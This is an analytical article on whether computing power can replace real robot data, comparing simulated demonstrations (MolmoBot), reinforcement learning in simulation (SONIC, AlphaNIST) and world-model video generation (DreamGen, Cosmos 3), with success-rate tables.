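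The technical paper, *MolmoB0T* (2026), describes how the software makes a demonstration. To show a robot putting a mug in a bowl, the software chooses one of more than 200,000 ready-made indoor scenes and adds the two objects. It randomly varies the lighting, textures, friction and cameras (domain randomization). Then it looks up a list of possible grasps for the mug, removes any that the arm can't reach or that would make the gripper hit something, and uses the best one left. A planner moves the arm through a fixed sequence: approach, grasp, lift, move above the bowl, lower, release and return. To open a door, the planner instead calculates an arc around the hinge and moves the gripper along it.

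The planner relies on exact positions from the simulator, so it would be much less useful on a real robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. The policy receives only camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction, and learns to make the movements that the planner made with perfect information.

The software also makes the demonstrations slightly imperfect. It adds random errors of up to 2 cm to the gripper's movements, and if the robot drops an object, the planner starts again, up to three times. The recording includes the mistake and the recovery, and training samples these retries three times as heavily as ordinary moments. The policy therefore also learns to recover from small slips, which helps with the main weakness of behavioral cloning.

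The planner succeeded in about 80% of attempts to pick something up with a tabletop arm, but in only about 25% of attempts to open things like drawers and cabinets with a larger robot. After discarding failures, Ai2 had 1.7 million demonstrations totaling 5,704 hours. They cover about 94,000 environments and more than 11,000 objects for the robot to handle.

Making the demonstrations took about 6,500 hours of time on Nvidia A100 GPUs, or $2 to $5 per hour of robot data. One GPU produced a little under an hour of data per hour. The researchers estimate that a teleoperator produces about 20 minutes, because of resets and mistakes, so a GPU was only 2.6 times as fast as a person. The large advantage comes from running 100 GPUs at once. At the same rate, producing Nvidia's 6,500 hours of data in 11 hours would take about 670 GPUs. Nvidia used a different simulator and different tasks, so its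 number could be much higher or lower, but it is hard to judge efficiency from the time alone.

### MolmoBot on real robots

The main MolmoBot policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. That pretraining included many pictures of the real world. During training on simulated robots, Ai2 kept the part that processes images unchanged so that it wouldn't adapt to the quirks of simulated images.

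The researchers tested the policies on a real Franka arm in four rooms at two institutions. Each policy made three attempts at each of 40 pick-and-place tasks, such as putting a banana on a towel. For comparison, they ran π0 and its successor π0.5, both trained on real robot data. MolmoBot-Pi0 has the same architecture as π0 but learned only from Ai2's simulated demonstrations. The table shows successes out of 30 trials per room.

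| Policy | Robot data | Workroom | Kitchen | Bedroom | Office | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 27 | 21 | 26 | 21 | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated | 18 | 16 | 7 | 15 | 56 of 120 (46.7%) |
| π0.5 | Real | 8 | 19 | 3 | 17 | 47 of 120 (39.2%) |
| π0 | Real | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 11 of 120 (9.2%) |

(The paper's introduction gives 46.5% for MolmoBot-Pi0.) These results are strong evidence that zero-shot transfer can work for picking up and placing rigid objects. They give better support than the GR00T N1 results to the most ambitious reading of "compute is data", which is that simulation can replace real robot recordings. But a robot that fails one time in five still isn't ready for most jobs.

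### What the comparison with π0 isolates

MolmoBot-Pi0 has the same architecture as π0 but succeeded five times as often, so the difference must come from training. The researchers attribute it to their data, but the datasets differ in more than whether they are simulated or real.

The versions of π0 and π0.5 in the test had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real data and then from DROID, an open dataset of 350 hours of teleoperation covering 86 tasks. Ai2 trained its policies for the Franka arm only on picking things up and putting them down, the tasks the test measured. It also randomized the camera's position, whereas DROID's external cameras mostly look over the robot's left or right shoulder.

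Camera position seems to matter a great deal. Only the kitchen, one of the four rooms, had a DROID-style camera position. π0.5 succeeded in 19 trials there, compared with 21 for MolmoBot, 16 for MolmoBot-Pi0, and 26 for a version of MolmoBot that used only the current image. In the workroom and bedroom combined, π0.5 succeeded in 11 of 60 trials and MolmoBot in 53. The rooms differed in other ways too, so the camera may not explain all of the difference. The results still partly favor simulation, because Ai2 could train for new camera positions by changing a setting, while the DROID teams would have had to record more data.

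The model's design also accounts for much of MolmoBot's lead. MolmoBot succeeded in 48 more trials than π0.5. MolmoBot-Pi0, which learned from the same simulated dataset as MolmoBot, succeeded in only nine more than π0.5, a difference that could easily be chance. However, π0.5 includes design improvements that MolmoBot-Pi0 lacks, so comparing these two models may understate the value of the simulated data.

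Ai2's experiment shows that a large simulated dataset designed for a particular skill can beat real data collected for broader purposes. It doesn't show that an hour of simulation is as useful as an hour of real recording. To isolate the effect of simulation, researchers would have to train two identical models, one on simulated demonstrations and the other on the same number of real ones, with the same tasks and range of camera positions. Ai2 didn't do this, and recording thousands of hours of matching real data would be very expensive.

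### More demonstrations or more variety

Nvidia's argument also depends on robots continuing to improve as computers generate more data. Ai2 tested this by training policies to pick up objects using 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 demonstrations from the same 5,000 environments. Success on the real robot rose with the amount of data. This supports Nvidia's argument, since making more demonstrations in existing scenes takes almost no human work. But Ai2 tested only one simple skill, with at most 50,000 demonstrations, and each real-world result came from only 30 trials.

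Variety helped less than Ai2 had expected. With the total fixed at 50,000 demonstrations, increasing the number of object categories from 10 to 100 improved success in simulation, but success on the real robot soon leveled off. Adding environments had little effect in simulation or on the real robot. The researchers suggest that the pretrained image model can already handle unfamiliar backgrounds, and that a few categories contain enough different shapes to learn grasping from. If they are right, real images and text from the web supplied some of the variety that the simulated data would otherwise have needed.

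### Where scripts run out

MolmoBot did much worse on doors. Ai2 generated 79,000 simulated demonstrations of a wheeled, two-armed robot opening doors, and a policy trained only on these opened 77.7% of doors in simulation. In nine trials on three real doors, it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults affected five of the nine trials, including both successes, so the exact rate doesn't mean much. Three of the four grasps were on the one door whose handle position was common in the training data. The other two doors had handles on the right, which was rare in simulation. More simulation might fix this problem, but the engineers needed real trials to discover it.

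Other tasks are harder to add. A planner needs a list of places to grasp and a rule for what to do next. Both are fairly simple for a mug, but a crumpled towel has a different shape every time, so a list made in advance won't help, and folding it has no rule as simple as following the arc around a hinge. The simulator also has to predict how the cloth will move. Docca reports that Isaac Lab 3.0 can now model cloth and cables, but this doesn't provide a script for folding. MimicGen can copy a person's technique without a script, but it was tested only on rigid objects, and its formula assumes that the object keeps its shape.

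*MolmoB0T* predicts that real data will still be useful for behavior that nobody can script and tasks that are difficult to simulate. It adds that reliable robots may need recordings from the place where they will work, including recordings of their own failures there.

Ai2 argues that the bottleneck is moving from collecting data to designing better virtual worlds, which can scale with computing power. That seems right for scenes and objects, which software can arrange in many combinations. It is less true of new tasks, because a programmer has to write the steps and a test for success for each one, while a teleoperator can start as soon as somebody describes the task. Ai2's dataset has about 16 times as many hours as DROID but covers only 8 tasks, compared with DROID's 86.

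## Learning by trial and error in simulation

MimicGen needs a person to demonstrate each kind of task, and Ai2's planner needs a programmer to write out the steps. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward that scores the robot's attempts. This is the most literal form of "compute is data", because the computer produces the experience itself. Reinforcement learning works very well for walking but much less reliably for tasks done with the hands.

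### States, actions and rewards

In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a single controller for the whole body of Unitree's G1 humanoid. The team works at Nvidia and published its training settings, which makes *SONIC* a good example of the method.

Fifty times a second, the policy receives the robot's joint angles and speeds, the direction of gravity, how fast the body is turning, the policy's recent actions, and the movement the robot should follow next. It outputs an action, which is a target angle for each of 29 joints. The simulator computes what happens, and a program calculates the reward.

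Most of SONIC's reward measures how closely the robot matches the target movement. One term is 2·exp(−d²/0.1²), where d is the typical position error, in meters, of the head, wrists and ankles. An error of 5 cm gives 1.56 points, 10 cm gives 0.74 and 20 cm gives 0.04. The program subtracts penalties for jerky movements and for bending joints past their limits.

Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

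J(π) = E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With SONIC's value of 0.99, a reward one second away counts 61% as much as an immediate one. The outer average runs over the randomized physics settings ξ (domain randomization). Luo and colleagues varied the friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.6, shifted the robot's center of mass by up to 10 cm and gave the robot random pushes.

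The policy includes some randomness, so robots in similar situations try slightly different actions. A second network, called the critic, predicts the reward to expect from each state. The update makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it leads to less. SONIC uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small so that one lucky batch of attempts can't ruin the policy.

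The software makes a few training passes over the latest attempts, discards them, and has the robots practice again with the new policy. Unlike teleoperation recordings, this experience never becomes a dataset that a company can store and reuse, so further training requires more simulation.

### Four centuries of practice in a week

SONIC's training ran 4,096 simulated robots on each of 128 GPUs, or 524,288 in total. Between updates, each robot took 24 steps, which is 0.48 seconds of movement. Over 50,000 updates, that comes to 6 hours and 40 minutes per robot.

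524,288 robots × 24,000 seconds ≈ 12.6 billion seconds ≈ 400 years

Training took seven days, so the computers produced about 57 years of experience per day. Counting the time for updates, each simulated robot moved at about 1/25 the speed of a real one, so the speed came entirely from running so many at once.

Each GPU training SONIC produced about 160 hours of practice per hour, while each of Ai2's GPUs produced just under one hour of demonstrations. This is partly because SONIC's policy doesn't use a camera, so the simulator didn't have to render images.

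Nvidia's *Robotics and Edge AI* credits Skild AI with gaining "a millennium of experience within days". At SONIC's rate, 1,000 simulated years would take about 18 days on 128 GPUs, or four to five days on 512, so the claim is plausible. But simulated time is a poor measure of learning, because the robots spend much of their early training falling over.

### Why it works for walking

Luo and colleagues tested SONIC on a real G1 with 124 different movements, one attempt each. The robot completed 123, compared with all 124 in simulation, which is one of the smallest sim-to-real gaps in robotics. The test shows that the robot can stay upright and follow a movement, but not that it can do a job.

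Walking and balance avoid several of the mismatches between simulation and reality that spoil other skills. The policy needs no camera images, so the simulator's graphics don't have to look real. The most important object in the scene is the robot's own body, which engineers can measure once. Floors are mostly rigid, and simulating a wide range of friction values covers most of them. The remaining errors were largest at the feet, where the robot touched the ground. On the real robot, the upper body was off by 22.2 mm on average, compared with 21.8 mm in simulation, and the feet by 53.7 mm, compared with 29.0 mm.

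The reward also gives the robot feedback at every step, so it can learn before it finishes a task. For example, a robot that is about to fall scores lower than one that is upright. SONIC's reward is based on 700 hours of human motion capture, of which 611 were usable after the team removed movements the robot couldn't perform, such as sitting down on a chair. The recordings show where a body should be but not which motor commands get it there. The robots learned those commands through more than 5,000 hours of practice for every hour of recording. SONIC therefore needed a lot of human data, though no robot demonstrations.

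More data, larger networks and more GPUs all improved the results in simulation. On unfamiliar kinds of movement, the smallest network failed 2.0% of the time and the largest 0.4%. But OpenHomie, a walking controller trained with a reward written only for walking, stopped improving beyond 8 GPUs. More computing power seems to help only while a controller still has something new to learn from its training.

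Using the method no longer requires a cluster. *SONIC-K1* (2026) used a single GPU to port SONIC to the K1, a smaller humanoid from Booster Robotics.

Nvidia's best-known examples are company demonstrations. Disney trains character robots such as Olaf with its own physics simulator, Kamino, running in Newton and Isaac Lab, according to Nvidia's keynote transcript. Agility Robotics trained a whole-body controller for its humanoid Digit in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, according to Nvidia's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026). Digit works at sites run by the logistics company GXO and the manufacturer Schaeffler, which is better evidence of usefulness than a stage demonstration but isn't a measured success rate.

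### Why hands are harder

The G1 had learned to balance through simulated practice, but Luo and colleagues went back to teleoperation to teach it to handle objects. People recorded between 200 and 3,900 demonstrations per task, and a GR00T N1.5 model learned from these demonstrations which movement commands to send to SONIC. The robot put an apple on a plate in 18 of 20 trials. In 6 of 10 trials, it carried a soda can to a trash can, opened the lid with a foot pedal and threw the can in. Its average success rate over five tasks was 75%.

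One reason is that contact is hard to simulate. Whether a nut tilts, jams or catches the wrong thread depends on forces between surfaces a fraction of a millimeter apart. Nvidia says that simulating such contacts fast enough for reinforcement learning "has long been viewed as computationally intractable". *Factory* (2022) made it practical for a nut and bolt, but still divided the job into three phases and trained a separate policy for each.

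Soft objects add a different difficulty because they take many more numbers to describe. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid mug. A cable modeled as a chain of 100 short links needs about 200 more to describe its bends, and cloth needs thousands. All of these numbers change whenever the gripper moves.

The reward is also harder to write. Rewarding only the finished job failed in the 2017 hammering experiment, but a robot that earns points for partial progress too, such as moving its gripper close to a part, may learn to collect those points without finishing the job. Some tasks need human guidance as well. In *From Simulation to Reality*, a dissertation on robot learning, simulated hands could learn to play the piano from sheet music once experts had marked which finger should play each note.

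Finally, somebody has to build the scene. A walking robot can practice every movement on much the same ground, but a robot that packs boxes needs the boxes, their contents and the shelf. Bailey (2026), in *Build a Robot Pick-and-Place Simulation with SimReady Assets*, explains how to simulate an arm moving a drinks can. Nvidia's ready-made models of the can, arm and gripper already include mass, joints and collision shapes, and a coding agent assembles the scene. *SimReady 에셋으로 Isaac Sim에서 UR17G 팔이 캔을 옮기는 픽 앤 플레이스 만들기* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, lists the workspace, the starting positions and the code that controls the arm as work left to the user. It also notes that the gripper's test file skipped the test of gripping and lifting an object. The finished example has a can in a fixed position and no camera, and it doesn't establish that the arm would work on real hardware.

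Coding agents may reduce this work. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses research in which agents built the simulated scenes and wrote the reward functions for tasks such as dropping a syringe into a disposal box, with no demonstrations. If this works widely, computing power will replace some of the engineers' time as well as the teleoperators', though somebody will still have to check that the agent's simulation resembles the real task.

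### Twenty assembly tasks, in simulation

*AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measured evidence that more computing can solve difficult contact tasks. The team, from Nvidia and the University of Washington, trained one policy on all 20 tasks of a standard assembly board from NIST, the US standards institute. The robot has to pick up pegs, gears, nuts and electrical connectors, some only 4 mm across, and fit each into place. It earns one point when the part is within 1 mm of its final position and nothing for partial progress. The only other part of the reward is a small penalty for violent movements.

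A robot starting from scratch would almost never earn that point. The researchers therefore started attempts at many stages, with the part on the table, in the gripper or already half inserted. The software recorded the success rate p from each starting point and chose each one with probability roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)). This gives a weight of 0.5 to a starting point from which the robot succeeds half the time and about 0.1 to one from which it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time, so the robots mostly practiced the stages they had partly learned.

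With about 65,000 simulated robots, the policy reached 98.2% success during training and used 410 GPU-hours. By the same calculation as for SONIC, that is about 66 years of practice. Twenty policies trained separately used 39 times as many GPU-hours and averaged 81.4% success. They almost never succeeded on three tasks with very small parts, but the shared policy could apply what it had learned from larger parts.

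The team also varied the number of robots and tried a second reward, which added points for moving the gripper near the part and for turning the part the right way.

| Simulated robots | Years of practice | Success, reward for completion only | Success, extra points for progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 38.6% | about 12% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 78.9% | about 12% |
| 256,000 | 270 | 97.4% | 77.4% |

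The engineers changed only the amount of simulation, and the policy went from failing most of the time to failing one time in 38, which is consistent with Nvidia's argument. The last column shows that performance also depends heavily on the reward. The extra points, which were meant to help, made the shared policy far worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the points favored different partial solutions for differently shaped parts.

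The policy also found techniques that nobody had demonstrated, which software that multiplies human demonstrations can't do. It dropped a peg it was holding by the middle and picked it up again near one end, so that enough of it stuck out to go into the hole. It moved a small nut along its thread by tapping one side. Policies trained on several parts at once chose their own order, and one of them completed ten assemblies in a row in 84% of attempts.

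All of these results come from simulation. The policy received the exact shapes and positions of the parts as point clouds, whereas a real robot would have to estimate them with a camera. Zhang and colleagues list perception errors, delays and inaccurate contact as untested, and any of these could matter a great deal when the tolerance is a millimeter.

### Isaac Lab 3.0 and Newton

Isaac Lab is the training framework that runs on Isaac Sim. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* explains that a framework supplies the tasks, rewards and parallel copies, and that how fast it produces experience often limits reinforcement learning.

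These simulations run on Newton, a physics engine that Nvidia developed with Google DeepMind and Disney Research. The Linux Foundation manages it as an open-source project, according to The Robot Report's 2025 article on the beta release. Many simulators calculate contact at a few points, but Newton can calculate pressure across the whole area where two surfaces meet, which Nvidia says makes grasping and touch more realistic. This should help with a rubber fingertip, for example, which flattens against whatever it holds.

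With Isaac Lab 3.0, researchers can switch between Newton and the older PhysX engine, and coding agents can set up training environments. Docca reports up to 2.5 times the training throughput of Isaac Lab 2.3 with PhysX. Nvidia measured this on one benchmark, where a robot hand handles objects using camera images. At that rate, a ten-day training run would take four days, though the figure doesn't measure how realistic the simulation is. Both the framework and the physics engine changed, so the gain doesn't come from Newton alone, and "up to" suggests that other tasks gain less.

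### Refining a policy that already works

Isaac Lab 3.0 also includes a library for applying reinforcement learning to pretrained models such as GR00T. Practice in simulation can make a policy that learned by imitation more reliable, and starting from such a policy avoids much of the trouble with rare rewards. If the policy already succeeds once in ten attempts, a batch of 4,096 attempts contains about 410 successes to learn from. If an untrained policy succeeds once in a million attempts, it takes about 244 such batches on average to get one success.

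MicroAGI, a robotics company, used this method to train a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables. The company started with Nvidia's GR00T 2 and continued training it in Isaac Lab 3.0 and Newton, with software agents building and calibrating the simulation. Docca presents this as an example of what the tools can do, so it is a company demonstration rather than a measured result. It is still interesting because simulators used to handle objects like cables badly.

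Skild AI uses the same two stages. According to Nvidia, it trains its model on human video, teleoperation and simulation, then strengthens it with reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab. Skild AI has announced that the model will control robots assembling Nvidia's Blackwell computers with Foxconn. The announcement is a company claim about a commercial project, and Nvidia both supplies the training software and makes the computers.

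Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a robot model that learns soccer by playing against recent versions of itself in Isaac Sim. Scoring is its only objective, and its opponents improve as it does. The company reports more than 140 simulated years of play and says real robots can use the resulting skills on a field. But Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) notes that drills based on human movements came before the self-play, so human data gave the robot a start here too.

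### Vedder's case for practice in rebuilt scenes

The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects this combination to win. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he argues that robotics will follow the path of language models. Developers first trained those models to imitate text from the web, then carefully chosen examples. The models still made confident mistakes, because imitation rewards an answer that looks right. Reinforcement learning improved them by scoring whether the final answer was correct, and Vedder writes that it now uses most of the computing power in training.

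Vedder thinks robots are still at the imitation stage and have a similar problem with reliability. Developers can reduce a robot's mistakes by having people correct it as it works and adding the corrections to its training data, but Vedder thinks it is unrealistic to do this for every new task. He proposes rebuilding real scenes in a conventional physics simulator, letting a pretrained policy practice there by reinforcement learning, and then returning it to the real robot. He has "a high degree of confidence" in this approach. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a similar plan, and the company took over the simulation startup SceniX in July 2026 to pursue it.

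If Vedder is right, robot makers will need enormous amounts of simulation, which is good for Nvidia. They will also need many real demonstrations for the first stage and real scenes to copy for the second. His recipe therefore supports the idea that computing power multiplies real data rather than replaces it.

The argument is also most vulnerable in its comparison with language models. When a language model practices mathematics, a proof that passes the checker is correct everywhere, but a movement that earns a robot its reward in a simulator has only been shown to work under that simulator's physics. According to *Factory*, simulation developers commonly find that reinforcement learning agents "reveal and exploit any inaccuracies or instabilities in the simulator". With more computing power, an agent searches for such errors more thoroughly, so its policy can get better in simulation while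 getting worse on the robot. Rebuilding the scene from photographs doesn't solve this, because photographs show the shape of a plug but not how much force it takes to push it in.

SONIC shows that a policy can avoid relying on errors in the simulator's physics. Its policy had 400 simulated years to exploit them and still completed 123 of 124 movements on a real robot. Randomized physics and penalties for extreme movements seem to be enough for walking. Tight-fitting parts leave much less room for error. AlphaNIST's tapping technique for nuts, for example, might be a clever use of friction, or it might only work with the simulator's version of friction.

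Training on real robots avoids the question of whether simulated contact forces are accurate, but it is slow. *VE2VF* (2026) used reinforcement learning on physical robots to insert a peg, an Ethernet connector and a gear, then tested the policies on eight tasks from the same NIST board that AlphaNIST simulates. Even 100 robots working around the clock would need eight months to collect AlphaNIST's 66 years of experience, so real-world training has to succeed with far fewer attempts. Zhang and colleagues plan to train with randomized contact and delays and to run their own policy on the physical board with real sensors. If the policy can still put the nuts on, Vedder's argument will be much stronger.

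## Generating new robot behaviour with world models

Reinforcement learning helps only if the simulator's physics is accurate enough and somebody has built the scene. A world model instead learns from video how scenes change. Given a photo of a robot next to a watering can and an instruction to water the flowers, it can produce a video of the robot watering them, even if no robot has done so in that room. Unlike MimicGen and Ai2's planner, a world model can produce movements that nobody has recorded or scripted for the robot. However, a policy can't copy the video until somebody adds the robot's actions, and the movements may not work on a real robot.

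### Linking video to actions

Suppose v₀ is the current camera image, v is the video that follows, a is the series of actions the robot takes during that video, and ℓ is the instruction. A network trained on both video and actions can predict either from the other, or both at once.

In forward dynamics, p(v | v₀, a), the model predicts the video from the current image and the robot's actions. If the gripper closes and rises 10 cm, the model predicts what the camera will see, so it can serve as a simulator. In inverse dynamics, p(a | v₀, v), the model estimates the actions from the video. If the video shows the gripper rising, the model estimates the movement that caused it. In joint prediction, p(v, a | v₀, ℓ), the model receives only the current image and the instruction, and predicts both what the robot should do and how the scene will look as a result.

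The rules of probability connect the three:

p(v, a | v₀, ℓ) = p(v | v₀, ℓ) · p(a | v₀, v, ℓ)

The first factor on the right is an ordinary video generator, and the second is an inverse dynamics model, so a team can generate the video and then work out the actions.

### How DreamGen makes a demonstration

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) took this approach. Most of the team worked at Nvidia, and their method generalises the one that turned GR00T N1's 88 hours of teleoperation into 827 hours of video.

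The researchers began by fine-tuning a video model on teleoperation recordings of the robot, because a model trained on internet video can show roughly what pouring looks like, but not how a particular arm bends. In most of the robot experiments they used WAN2.1, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged, to preserve what the model had learned from the internet. Without fine-tuning, the best of four video models followed the instruction in at most 6.4% of robot videos, according to an automated judge. After fine-tuning, WAN2.1 followed it in 72% of videos of behaviors that weren't in the recordings.

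Next, the researchers photographed the scene with the objects in different positions and wrote an instruction, and the adapted model continued each photo as a new video. Somebody still has to take the photos, but that is much less work than steering a robot through the task.

An inverse dynamics model then estimated the actions. It looks at two frames and predicts the series of actions between them, then moves one step along the video and repeats. The team trained it on the same teleoperation recordings as the video model. It receives no instruction and no joint readings, so it has to learn how the robot's movements look. (The team also tried a model that describes the change between two frames in a code of its own. This needs no recorded actions from the robot in question, and in simulation it worked about as well when the researchers mixed generated and real data.)

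Finally, they trained a policy on the images, instructions and estimated actions. Generated videos don't include the joint readings a policy normally receives, so the researchers set those inputs to zero. This did no harm in their early tests.

### What the robots learned

Jang and colleagues first used generated demonstrations to supplement a few real ones. The nine tasks included several that are hard to model in a physics simulator, such as folding towels, wiping up liquid, hammering and scooping M&Ms.

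| Robot | Tasks | Real demonstrations per task | Generated demonstrations per task | Success, real only | Success, real and generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GR1 humanoid | 4 | 10 (25 for folding) | 300 | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm | 3 | 10 | 100 | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100, a low-cost arm | 2 | 10 or 13 | 40 or 50 | 21% | 45.5% |

Success rates rose on all three robots, but they still failed more than half the time. The SO-100 improved the most with the fewest generated demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations wasn't the main influence, though the tasks also differed.

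In a simulated kitchen, the team increased the number of generated demonstrations to 240,000, which took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs. The success rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. This supports Nvidia's argument, since performance kept improving as the computers generated more data, but each improvement required more data than the last. If going from 1,000 demonstrations to 10,000 adds five percentage points, the next five points take another 90,000. A policy trained only on generated data succeeded in 20.6% of attempts across 24 tasks.

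The more surprising experiment involved behaviors the robot had never performed. The researchers adapted a video model to the GR1 with 2,884 recordings, all of the robot picking things up and putting them down. They then generated 50 videos for each of 14 other behaviors, such as opening a laptop and using a vacuum cleaner, and trained GR00T N1 on those videos alone. It scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for a version trained on the pick-and-place recordings. The scores include partial credit, such as half a success for picking up the bottle in the pouring task. But even with partial credit, the pick-and-place version scored zero on eight of the tasks, while the version trained on generated videos averaged 42% on them. That version's scores ranged from 10% for closing a lunchbox to 90% for hitting a keyboard and 95% for watering flowers.

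The team also photographed ten places where nobody had recorded the robot and generated videos from those photos. The resulting policies scored 28.5% on 13 tasks there, some familiar and some new, compared with zero for the policy trained in a single lab.

Software that multiplies human demonstrations could not have done this, because there were no such demonstrations of these tasks. But the video model had presumably been trained on many internet videos of people pouring water and opening laptops, and the robot recordings taught it how the GR1 would look doing the same. So the team used computing power to combine two kinds of real data, and it writes that doing this for a robot with no recordings remains an open problem.

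The experiments also don't compare generated demonstrations with real ones for the new behaviors, which matters for Nvidia's claim. They show that 50 generated demonstrations are much better than none, but nobody recorded 50 real ones. If real demonstrations would have given a success rate of 80%, the generated ones are a cheap but weak substitute. If they would have given 50%, teleoperation would hardly have been worth the trouble.

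Nvidia turned the method into a product called GR00T-Dreams. In May 2025 it said its researchers had used this kind of data to develop GR00T N1.5, the successor to GR00T N1, in 36 hours, compared with nearly three months for collecting data by hand. That would be about 60 times as fast, but recording the robot data that the video model needs must have taken longer than 36 hours. As with GR00T N1's simulated demonstrations, the time also means little without the number of processors used.

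### One network for video and actions

DreamGen needs separate networks for generating video, estimating actions and controlling the robot. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 does all three jobs (*Cosmos 3*, 2026).

Cosmos 3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but each layer has two sets of parameters. One set, called the reasoner, processes text and images and writes text. The other, called the generator, produces images, video, sound and actions. Both start from the same pretrained vision-language model. The generator can use everything the reasoner has computed, but the reasoner can't use what the generator computes, so learning to make video doesn't damage the reasoner's ability to understand a scene.

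The generator learns by removing noise. During training, the software mixes clean data x₀ with random noise ε:

x_σ = σε + (1 − σ)x₀

At σ = 0.25, for example, the input is three parts data and one part noise. The network learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from data to noise, so it can start with pure noise and move step by step in the opposite direction until it reaches a clean video.

Switching between the kinds of prediction only requires changing where noise is added. The network learns forward dynamics when the actions are clean and the video is noisy, and inverse dynamics when the video is clean and the actions are noisy. When both are noisy, it has to generate them together. The same recording can be used for all three tasks.

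Different machines have different controls, so Nvidia converts them into a shared format that describes movement through space. If T_t is the position and orientation of a gripper at moment t, its action is

ΔT_t = T_{t−1}⁻¹ T_t

which is the movement since the previous moment, from the gripper's own point of view. It takes nine numbers, three for the change in position and six for the rotation. The format describes a person's wrist, a car or a moving camera in the same way. A robot's action also includes how far its gripper is open, and a person's includes the positions of the fingertips. Each type of body has its own small input and output layers, but they all share the main network, so video of human hands can help to train a model that will later predict the movements of a robot.

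The model comes in three sizes: Edge with 4 billion parameters, Nano with 16 billion and Super with 64 billion. Nvidia released Nano and Super in June and Edge, which is small enough to run on a device, in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model and expands its physical AI push* (2026).

### The recordings behind Cosmos 3

PYMNTS's *Nvidia Ships the Foundation Model Physical AI Has Been Waiting For* (2026) describes Cosmos 3 as generating environments that "replace costly real-world data collection". Nvidia still collected a great deal of data to build it, training the generator first on 767 million images and 348 million video clips, then on 61,300 hours of video with matching actions.

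| Source of actions | Hours | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's hands and heads, filmed by a camera they wore | 41,300 | 67.4% |
| Nvidia's own driving recordings | 10,000 | 16.3% |
| Robots, from open datasets | 5,400 | 8.7% |
| Camera movements, estimated from ordinary video | 4,600 | 7.5% |

The robot data alone is about 60 times the 88 hours of teleoperation used to train GR00T N1. Robots from one company, AgiBot, supplied about four-fifths of the new robot data. Nvidia kept failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the model was also trained on examples of actions going wrong. The recordings of people are a proprietary dataset that would take one person almost 20 years to record at 40 hours a week.

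A robot company that downloads Cosmos 3 can avoid repeating this work, which eases its own data shortage, but only because others have already made the recordings. Nvidia says real-world data is no longer a moat, which may be true for its customers but not for Nvidia itself.

The test results show how much these recordings contributed. Nvidia took versions of the model from before and after the training on actions and gave both the same further training on DROID, the open teleoperation dataset. Each then received one image and 16 actions and had to predict the next 16 frames, about a second of movement. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

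PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared error of the pixels on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Higher is better, and three more decibels (dB) mean half the squared error.

| Model | Before the action data | After the action data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nano, 16 billion parameters | 23.24 dB | 25.52 dB |
| Super, 64 billion parameters | 22.69 dB | 26.04 dB |

Ctrl-World, an earlier model built for this purpose, scored 22.99 dB. In this test, adding recordings of actions helped more than using a larger network. Nano with the action data easily beat Super without it, though Super is four times the size.

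The score is a weak measure of whether a robot could learn from the video, because it averages error over the whole image, which is mostly background. A prediction would also score 26 dB if it were perfect except for a cup covering 1% of the image, where every pixel was wrong by half the brightness range, even though the cup matters most for the robot's task.

Nvidia also turned Nano into a policy by training it on DROID to predict the robot's next 32 actions together with the video, which makes it a world action model. On RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, it succeeded in 39.7% of attempts with specific instructions, compared with 28.1% for π0.5 and 30.2% for the version of Nano without the earlier action data. With vague instructions, its success rate fell to 20.6%.

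There was little evidence from real robots when Nvidia published the paper. The policy ranked first on RoboArena, where people with a DROID robot run two unnamed policies on the same task and choose the better one. Its score of 1,870 came from only 20 comparisons and had a standard deviation of 122. The second-placed policy scored 1,785 from 157 comparisons, so the order could easily have been due to chance.

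### Did simulated video improve Cosmos 3?

Nvidia also trained Cosmos 3 on five datasets of synthetic video from its own simulators. They cover driving, robots, warehouses, physical interactions such as collisions and fluids, and digital humans. Nvidia wanted to show the model situations that are rare in web video, which is what it says synthetic data is for.

To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned Nano on each dataset separately and then on all five. They tested its text-to-video generation on a benchmark with a separate score for each subject.

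| Training data added | Overall | Robots | Humans | Physics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.67 | 87.37 | 85.46 | 94.58 |
| Driving | 79.76 | 88.26 | 84.91 | 94.58 |
| Robots | 79.66 | 87.60 | 84.99 | 94.50 |
| Warehouses | 79.74 | 87.97 | 85.01 | 94.79 |
| Physical interactions | 79.62 | 88.17 | 84.77 | 94.72 |
| Digital humans | 79.79 | 88.60 | 85.08 | 94.56 |
| All five | 79.77 | 87.68 | 84.99 | 94.67 |

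Mixing all five datasets raised the overall score by only 0.10 points out of 100. The score for human scenes fell in every version, including the one trained on 5,841 hours of digital humans.

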